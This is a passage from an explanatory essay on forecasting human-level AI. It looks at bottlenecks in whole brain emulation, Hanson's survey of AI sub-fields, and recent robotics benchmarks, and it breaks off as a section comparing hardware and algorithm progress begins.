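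They listed eleven levels of detail at which the cut-off might lie. They gave no computing estimate for the two coarsest, which treat the brain as abstract modules or connected regions, or for the finest, quantum mechanics. For each of the other eight, the table shows the year when they expected a million dollars to buy enough computing to run one human brain in real time. The slow trend is for ordinary computers, whose processing per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years. The fast trend is for supercomputers, where the same growth took 3.7 years.

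| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Year, slow trend | Year, fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, states of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
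| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A level 5 emulation, for example, divides the brain into about 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment needs 1,000 operations per time step, and there are 10,000 time steps a second, so the emulation needs about 10²² operations per second.

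In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the necessary detail somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4. The date for level 5 also shifts by 35 years depending on whether computing prices follow the fast or the slow trend. Actual prices have so far been between the two. At the price Carlsmith gave for a graphics processor in 2020, a million dollars bought at best 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. On the fast trend it would have bought 10¹⁸ by 2019, and on the slow trend it would not have bought 10¹⁶ until around 2029.

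A project with computing to spare could make up for some missing neuroscience by modeling the brain at a finer level. A coarse model needs little computing but a good theory of what groups of neurons do, while a fine one needs enormous computing but has parts whose physics is simpler and better understood. This makes neuroscience look like a soft bottleneck. However, a finer model also needs finer data, and electron microscopes, the standard tool for mapping synapses, show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry.

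Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that raw computing power and the funding for large automated scanning facilities were the factors most likely to hold emulation back.

### Drawing the dates at random

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the requirements into a forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs worked as follows:

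1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred around level 5, with a spread of about one level. This fixes the computing required.
2. Draw a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future curve for the price of computing. Each curve comes from fitting an S-shape, which eventually levels off, to a random resample of historical data. The hardware date is the year in which the budget first buys enough computing.
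3. Draw a year within the next thirty for serious work on scanning whole brains to begin.
4. Add a delay for scanning, from a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation of ten years (a negative draw counts as positive). Sandberg took the ten years from the project to sequence the human genome.
5. Add a separate delay for neuroscience to the same starting year, with a standard deviation of thirty years.
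6. Take the latest of the three dates.

The last step applies the maximum rule, which takes the latest of the three dates. The scanning and neuroscience dates are correlated because they share a starting year, while the hardware date is determined separately.

In the runs that produced an emulation, the median date was 2064 and the quartiles were 2053 and 2080. The chance of success before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all runs, the price curve levelled off too soon and emulation never became possible.

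### Which component comes last

Those results use computer data collected by Koh and Magee, and the choice of data changes the most likely bottleneck. With the series from the economist William Nordhaus that earlier versions of the model used, hardware came last in only 32% of successful runs, neuroscience in 51% and scanning in 17%.

Most of this reversal comes from runs that the shares exclude because emulation never arrives. With Nordhaus's data, computers never become powerful enough in 51% of runs, compared with 20% for the other series. Hardware is the bottleneck in all of these runs, and the last three rows of the table include them.

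| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, successful runs | 2064 | 2059 |
| Successful runs: hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Successful runs: neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Successful runs: scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| All runs: hardware last or never sufficient | 65% | 67% |
| All runs: neuroscience last | 28% | 25% |
| All runs: scanning last | 6% | 8% |

In both series, therefore, hardware is the component most likely to delay or prevent emulation, but the series differ on which component comes last if emulation succeeds. The same selection effect probably explains why the series with the more pessimistic hardware forecast gives the earlier median date. The runs that need the most computing tend never to achieve emulation, so the median is based mainly on the easier ones.

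But this agreement depends on the S-shaped curve. When Sandberg fitted a plain exponential to the long-run trend instead, computers improved more slowly, hardware was usually the last requirement to be met, and the median moved to 2115. With a faster exponential, scanning and neuroscience would again determine the date. Sandberg says the thirty-year spread for neuroscience is itself a guess. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to scale up a known kind of microscope, but nobody knows which past projects are comparable to turning scans into working models, and Sandberg expected this to become clear "too late to be useful". The model's results follow from guesses like these, so anyone who uses them to name the bottleneck in advance is relying on those guesses.

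### Warning time and the number of copies

Which component is ready last affects more than the date of the first human emulation. If hardware is last, researchers will have emulated smaller animals first, giving the public plenty of warning. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one at the same level of detail, and a macaque emulation 3 to 5 years before. If neuroscience is last, a sudden discovery could bring success after decades of little apparent progress, when outsiders have stopped paying attention. If scanning is last, there may be only a few scanned brains at first, so many emulations would be copies of the same few people.

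Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first emulation succeeded. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars can run at most one, and only a thousandth of one if the project needed its full billion dollars. If scanning or neuroscience is last, computers keep improving in the meantime, which creates a hardware overhang. Most such runs gave fewer than a thousand emulations per million dollars, but the top quarter gave several billion or more.

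Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, with good reason, because some of the price curves reach absurd values. At the top of the 90% range for 2100, a dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second. That would require a computer weighing three billion tonnes, by a physical limit Sandberg cites for computers that store each bit in a single atom. The smaller overhangs are much easier to believe, and even a few hundred emulations for a million dollars would greatly affect an economy that pays people for the same work.

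### Requirements missing from the list

A forecast that takes the latest of three dates will be too early if emulation also needs a slower technology outside the three. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) argues that most forecasts of emulation have this fault because they consider only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, many of which have prerequisites of their own. Alstott also found that forecasters could identify bottlenecks even when their estimates for the individual technologies were noisy. That would help researchers too, since work on the slowest prerequisite brings the date forward, while work on the others may not.

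*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists a simulated body in a simulated world as a fourth requirement. This is probably a minor requirement, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion FLOP per second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain itself would need.

A more serious omission from Sandberg's model was memory, which was left out because it seemed very likely to be sufficient many years before processing power. In the roadmap's projections, a million dollars would buy enough memory for level 5 by 2019, at least fourteen years before it would buy enough processing power. But Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips.

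The list of requirements has changed since 2008, when it consisted of scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model. Zanichelli and colleagues treat imaging the tissue and tracing the neurons in the images as one capability, mapping the brain's structure. They keep running the model as a requirement and add recording activity in living brains. Researchers had always needed such recordings to check their models, but by 2025 making them had become one of the hardest parts of brain emulation.

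### Putting computing first

The neuroscientist Henry Markram tried to start with the computer. His Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer, and in 2009 he told a conference audience that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union selected the Human Brain Project, which Markram then led, as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The project's best-known aim was to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer.

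Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 against the direction and management of the Human Brain Project. Many of them thought a large simulation was premature because nobody had the data to build it. In 2015 Markram lost control of the project, which shifted to brain atlases and shared computing tools. That year he and his colleagues also published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a tiny piece of rat cortex. They had measured only a small part of its wiring and used statistical rules to fill in the rest. The project ended in 2023, after spending around 600 million euros, without having simulated a human brain.

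The project is an imperfect test of the computing-first strategy, because nobody completed the original plan after disputes over management and a change of direction. Betting on computing power as the bottleneck was not foolish, since Sandberg and Bostrom had put it near the top of their own list, but more computing power would not have supplied the missing data on the brain's wiring.

A larger, more recent simulation supports the same point. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in 2024, using 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation took about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain time, 1/120 of normal speed, mostly because processors had to wait for messages from one another. The connections were guesswork. The researchers estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance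 scan of one of their team, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain with simple models of neurons is no longer far off. Schons estimates that a mouse brain would need about 20 current graphics processors and a human brain about 20,000. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives 10,000 to 40,000 for a human brain. AI companies already run clusters of that size. If emulation turns out to need level 6 or lower, hardware could still be the last of the three requirements to be met.

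### The cost of a wiring map

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two into one, so people have to check the result, a step called proofreading.

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map, of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts the effort at ten years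 for 166,700 neurons, including 44 person-years of proofreading, or just under half an hour of proofreading per neuron.

Mammals are much harder. Schons says proofreading a single mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches, can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would take about 1.5 million working years. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which Schons summarises, estimated that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. It put the cost of proofreading, or checking the software's work, at $7–21 billion, although most people would have thought of scanning as mainly a microscope problem.

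AI is now removing much of this cost. PATHFINDER, a tool that Google Research released in 2025, was trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognise plausible ones, and it rejects many of the errors that people used to find. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. The research organisation E11 Bio uses combinations of proteins to give each neuron a colour code that software can follow. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue up to twenty times with a water-absorbing polymer, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses and their proteins. Schons now thinks the three techniques together could produce a map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

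That estimate depends on proofreading becoming almost fully automatic. An 80-fold saving cuts the time per neuron from 40 hours to half an hour, but proofreading 70 million neurons would still take more than 19,000 working years. Progress so far is also confined to small samples. The largest detailed map of mouse tissue covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of them. In the comparable human sample, they have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Schons extrapolates to about $100 billion for a first complete map of a human brain. Reducing that to a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

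So scanning is still a long way from human scale, but people have found ways to speed it up. They had also known for years exactly what made it slow.

### From a wiring map to a working brain

The worm shows that a wiring map is not enough for brain emulation. Biologists have known how its roughly 300 neurons are connected since 1986, and Schons notes that a single chip of the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Two of Sandberg's three requirements have therefore been met for forty years. Researchers have built models that crawl in a simulated environment, but nobody has faithfully emulated the whole animal.

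Researchers lack data on how the neurons behave. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection, or how readily a neuron fires. Researchers have to work these out by recording living animals, and the worm is hard to record. Its head swings from side to side as it crawls, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half its neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely. With so little data, many different model settings can match the same recordings.

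Recording is even harder in large brains. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second, the rate Schons assumes, would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Mapping has an advantage because researchers can take their time with dead tissue, whereas a living brain limits how much light or how many electrodes they can put into it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map ever larger brains, but they expect single-cell recordings of those brains to stay incomplete for the foreseeable future. They propose learning, in small animals, how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, then applying the rules to brains that nobody can record in full, though no one has yet shown that this works.

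Research on the fruit fly offers some encouragement. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of its brain directly from a wiring map. The model was crude, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Every neuron had the same properties, and the strength of a connection was its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. Even so, when the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. This suggests that, at least in a fly, the map contains much of the information a modeller needs. But the model covered only feeding and grooming, with most of the brain silent, and it did not fly or learn. Mineault also points out that the wiring of a fly's brain varies little between flies and determines much of what the brain does, while a mammal's cortex depends far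 more on learning.

Within days of the male fly map's release, programmers had connected it to video games. In *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), one hobbyist describes running all 166,700 neurons faster than real time on a single consumer graphics card, so hardware is no obstacle to running a simple model of a fly. Most of the demonstrations, however, proved little about flies. In one, a fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said it had trained on a single track and could not cope with others. In several more, a separate trained program produced most of the behavior and the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

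Learning may be the hardest part to emulate. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen, weaken or disappear over hours and days. The microscopes that show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same synapse change. Most current models keep their synapses fixed. A model of a human brain with fixed synapses might react sensibly for a few minutes, but it could not form a new memory, so it would be a poor candidate for human-level AI.

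In mice, researchers have models of single brain regions. The largest model, according to the Allen Institute, includes 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex. Paul Allen founded the institute, and one of its investigators helped write the 2025 report.

### When emulation might arrive

The Allen Institute expects full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish larva in three to eight years, and a human emulation probably in a few decades. Schons gives an optimistic date in the late 2040s for a generic human brain, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows for another 20 to 50 years. Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 falls near the early end of that delay. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so progress may be slow partly because so little effort has gone into it.

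Emulation therefore fits the bottleneck argument well, because computing has advanced quickly while the necessary biological data is still lacking. But the missing data sets the pace for emulation, and human-level AI will probably come by a route that doesn't need a brain scan. Sandberg and Bostrom had already named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

AI could shorten the wait, as it has with proofreading. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers how fast emulation could follow if AI took over all the intellectual work. Laboratory-grown neurons would still need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments, and the post allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change over time. Testing the method on mice and then scanning a human brain would each take another two to four months. These steps have to happen largely in order, so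 even the optimistic total is 7 to 20 months.

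## Robin Hanson's survey of AI sub-fields

Researchers can also divide human-level AI into abilities. Language, vision, reasoning and robotics each have their own sub-field, with its own specialists and conferences. If a machine needs all these abilities to do what people do, the slowest sub-field determines when human-level AI arrives.

Robin Hanson, the economist who had disputed Moravec's hardware argument in 1998, based a forecast on this idea. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. After attending a 2012 conference on the use of probability in AI, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that in about twenty years the field had come 5–10% of the way from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 27% of the sentences true and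 thought only 8% described something important in the video. Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem.

A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with his guess. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and maybe many centuries. Over the next five years he asked specialists he met at conferences and talks what share of the distance to human level their sub-field had covered in the past twenty years, and whether progress had sped up or slowed down. He wanted them to judge each sub-field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can redraw the boundaries around whatever succeeded.

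The table shows most of the answers, which AI Impacts collected in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The last column assumes a constant pace. For example, a sub-field that covered 5% of the distance in twenty years would take 400 years to cover all of it, so 380 remain.

| Sub-field | Expert and year | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none | 380 |
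| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 180 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Kautz, 2016 | already past human level | not given | 0 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
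| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 180 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet certain conditions, as in drawing up a timetable, and computers were already better at it than people in the 1990s. Hanson informally surveyed only about fifteen people, usually one per sub-field. Cardie's and Kautz's estimates of progress in language differed by a factor of two, and using the lower estimate more than doubles the remaining time.

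### From progress reports to a bottleneck

Hanson turned these answers into a forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of brain emulations. At the pace the specialists reported, half the sub-fields would reach human level in two to four centuries. He added that human-level AI would probably take even longer, because it probably needs human-level ability in most sub-fields. This is a bottleneck argument because it ties the date to the slower sub-fields.

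The forecast depends heavily on whether human-level AI requires most sub-fields or all of them. If it required every sub-field in the table, it would have to wait for explanation, which is nearly 4,000 years away on Husfeldt's answer. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median sub-field does, which is 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer gives the same figure, since it implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020. AI Impacts acknowledged that the median might be the wrong choice. People might call a system human-level when only a few sub-fields were finished, or AI might need abilities for which no sub-field existed yet.

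The forecast also assumes that sub-fields advance separately, so that success in one does little for the others. Hanson defended this view in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought that intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specialised ones. Innovation generally comes from many small improvements and a few large ones, and he saw no reason for AI to be different.

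Hanson trusted veterans to judge how far AI was from human level because they had met more kinds of problem. Someone new to AI might see AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and conclude that machines were almost at human level, whereas a veteran could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most real tasks. He recalled that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything.

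### The same method with more people

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Each researcher estimated what fraction of the distance to human level the area they had worked in longest had covered since they joined it. The median answer implied that reaching human level would take 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 |
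|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the sub-field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience. This explains part of the gap, because respondents who had worked longer in a sub-field put human-level performance further away. To explain this pattern, AI Impacts considered that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or that most of the progress may have been recent. A researcher who joined in 1990 had to average the revival of neural networks with two slower decades that one who joined in 2010 had missed.

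The second explanation has some support. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress had accelerated, as did 44% of those who answered Hanson's question about it. Extrapolating at the average pace leaves out this reported acceleration. But the two surveys also covered different abilities. AI Impacts asked only machine-learning researchers, none of whom named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation as their area, and these could have been the slow areas.

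Researchers' estimates for machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years to human level, while estimates for narrower areas implied 44. This is hard to make sense of on any reading, since the whole field should not reach human level earlier than its parts if it depends on them all getting there.

### Counting inputs instead of years

Mark Xu and Carl Shulman made the more basic objection that it makes little sense to extrapolate progress at a constant rate when the effort behind it is growing exponentially. In their savings analogy, the goal is to turn one dollar into ten billion at 10% interest a year. Reaching the first billion, or 10% of the goal, takes about 217 years. A saver who extrapolated from that pace would expect the whole process to take about 2,174 years, but it takes about 241 because the remaining 90% takes only 24.

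The computing available to AI researchers had been growing in a similar way, so "the same rate of progress" for 372 years means 372 more years of that growth. Xu and Shulman worked out how much computing this would be:

1. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, so a project with the same share of it could spend roughly 10⁵ times as much.
2. The price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, so each dollar buys 10⁴⁸ times as much.
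3. Together these allow 10⁵³ times as much computing for the largest training run.
4. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, so the largest run at the end of the period would use about 10⁷⁶.

Xu and Shulman knew that physical limits would prevent any computer from reaching that figure, but they extrapolated to show what the forecast implies. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less than 10⁷⁶ FLOP, even counting all animal and human brains, so it is hard to believe that AI needs so much. Even the 142 years from the veterans in the 2016 survey would imply about 10⁴³ FLOP, which is less absurd but still comparable to evolution as a whole.

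They concluded that people's sense of how far AI has come toward human level must rise fastest near the end. For example, most people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as well short of 90% of the way there. But chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. By analogy, a sub-field that looks 5% finished could already have had much more than 5% of the growth in inputs it needs.

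Hanson did not respond to a draft of this argument, but his other work suggests two possible answers. One is to deny that a lack of computing held the sub-fields back. If researchers with unlimited computers would still not know what to program, then the amount of computing that becomes available over 372 years is no guide to how much human-level AI requires. This would fit his 1998 comment to Moravec that faster chips would not obviously help with problems limited by knowledge. But he has also suggested that better algorithms come mainly from better hardware, because researchers cannot explore many ideas until they have machines fast enough to try them.

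Alternatively, Hanson could agree to count inputs but measure them by the size of the economy. He has done something like this when writing about brain emulations. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of AI progress correspond to twenty doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, the remaining ten doublings could take ten months. By this measure, human-level AI needs an economy about a million times larger, a far smaller increase than 10⁵³ times the computing. But the measure works only if the falling price of computing contributed little to past progress, which is hard to reconcile with what larger neural networks have achieved since 2012.

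Xu and Shulman therefore give good reason to reject the figure of several centuries. Their argument doesn't settle whether some sub-fields lag far behind others, or whether human-level AI requires the slower ones to catch up.

### The list in 2026

Language has advanced the most. Cardie's answer implied that it would reach human level around 2093. In 2014 Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had become usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. General language models now translate, summarise and converse fluently. According to Epoch AI's *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, many can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. These models match or beat ordinary people on most of the tasks that language researchers were working on in 2012.

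Researchers in knowledge representation had tried to write down what people know as formal statements that a program could reason with. Language models learn much of the same knowledge from text, without anyone formalizing it. A specialist who judged the field by the quality of its formal statements could truthfully have reported little progress while language models were achieving much of the field's goal.

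Vision shows the same difference between a goal and a method. Meese studies how human vision works, and his 5% may still be a fair estimate of how much of it scientists understand. Machine vision could advance without a full understanding of human vision, and Epoch AI dates human-level performance at outlining objects in photographs to the 2010s.

Analogical reasoning is harder to score, because people haven't agreed on what would count as finishing it. But AI systems that prove major open theorems surely have to carry ideas from one problem to another, which suggests that the sub-field is much further along than Mitchell's 5%. Language models can tutor a student in almost any school subject, though it is less clear that students learn as much from them as from a good teacher. They explain most things well, but their explanations of how they reached their own answers are less reliable, because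 a plausible explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer. If Husfeldt meant this kind of explanation, the sub-field remains unfinished.

On a reasonable count, at least half of the sub-fields on Hanson's list were at or near human level by 2026. His extrapolation had put that point two to four centuries away. The sub-fields advanced together because large neural networks trained on text improved many of them at once. Each specialist had judged the methods within one sub-field, but the largest improvement came from a method that belonged to none of them. This shared progress also weakens the bottleneck argument, because needing several components adds less delay when they advance together.

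The survey's ranking of the sub-fields was not very accurate either. The three slowest in the survey were explanation, computer-assisted training and robotic grasping. Language models have since transformed training and at least part of explanation. Of the three, grasping has most clearly lagged.

### Moravec's paradox and the state of robotics

Moravec's paradox is that formal reasoning, which people find hard, is easy to build into a machine, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are difficult. For example, machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but still have trouble with laundry. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving how animals see and move for a very long time, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and therefore probably easier to match.

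Epoch AI thinks a skill's age alone doesn't explain the paradox, since basic communication is also old, yet computers communicate far faster than people. The skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept improving it. This would explain why the paradox surprises people. Walking and grasping seem easy because nearly everyone does them well, while mathematics seems hard because the best mathematicians are far more productive than typical ones. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to take over much of mathematics, research and software engineering before car repair, plumbing or surgery.

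Robots probably don't lack computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a human brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first thirty years, and leading AI systems already use more than that, along with far more data. So the brain's advantage at moving a body must come mainly from better algorithms.

In robotics, controlling the hands was for a long time harder than deciding what to do with them. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps. Another program had to turn steps like "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved the bigger obstacle. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce gripper positions directly. The largest version could give only one to three commands a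 second, which was too slow for many tasks.

By autumn 2026, general models had overtaken many specialised ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, first and second in its index of robot control. Across 21 language models, those better at writing code were usually also better at controlling robots, as one would expect if a general method were spreading to another sub-field. But the two leaders controlled robots much better than their coding scores predicted, and Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robotics. If so, part of the improvement came from deliberate work on a lagging component.

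Language models' results on simulated robot tasks are still uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then made ten scored attempts at each task in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model reached the goal every time in the walking task. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

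Performance on real robots is improving quickly from a low base. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first AI system in these tests to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

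Specialised models have improved too. On 10 November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes trials at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate. The trials were a proof of concept with a narrow set of parts, and one failure in 25 could still be costly on a production line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists large but incomplete gains on other tasks. The model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, while its predecessor had always failed at both.

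Speed and cost are further obstacles. In one test with real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace of progress since September continued for a year, the best model would complete nine in ten, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

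Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially after a jump. The best models made no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then improved sharply. In July, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, still described true dexterity as a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Rao also noted that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently.

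Robotics is probably the last large sub-field left on Hanson's list. It need not delay AI that reaches human level in most sub-fields, which is all his argument required. But a machine that can't load a dishwasher does not yet do nearly everything a person can, so robotics may well be the bottleneck for human-level AI in that fuller sense. The 2,000 years implied by Dollar's answer still looks far too long, because the extrapolation left out the acceleration he had reported to Hanson.

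### Every task and every job

In surveys, AI researchers give puzzlingly different forecasts for when machines could do the last remaining task and the last remaining occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation on those terms only by 2116.

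An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to differences in the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and said when machines could do it.

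This may explain much of the gap. The answers to both questions logically depend on the slowest item, but only the question about occupations made people think of it first. Someone asked about "every task" may picture an ordinary task and forget the difficult ones. The same effect could explain why machine learning as a whole seemed closer to human level than its parts in the 2016 survey. The explanation is still a guess, because the questions' wording differed in other ways too. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

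Hanson had cited the discrepancy in earlier surveys as a reason to distrust researchers who expect human-level AI in about fifty years. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he argued that people thinking abstractly about something distant tend to trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details. By 2023, though, his method no longer gave a long estimate. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from the share of progress that respondents reported in their own areas and got a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for every task and 93 for every occupation.

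People prompted to think about the last item can't necessarily identify it. Respondents in 2023 put wiring a house and proving publishable mathematical theorems among the tasks furthest in the future. Within three years AI systems were proving major open theorems, but wiring a house still required an electrician.

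## Chess, linear programming and SAT solving as tests of hardware against algorithms

Hanson's specialists had to judge progress from memory, and they couldn't say how much of it came from faster computers. Researchers can measure that share in some older areas of computing, where the problems have stayed the same for decades and many of the old programs still exist. With some effort, they can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

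Suppose a task takes an old program 1,000 minutes on an old machine. The table gives hypothetical times for all four combinations.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 minutes | 50 minutes |
| New program | 20 minutes | 1 minute |

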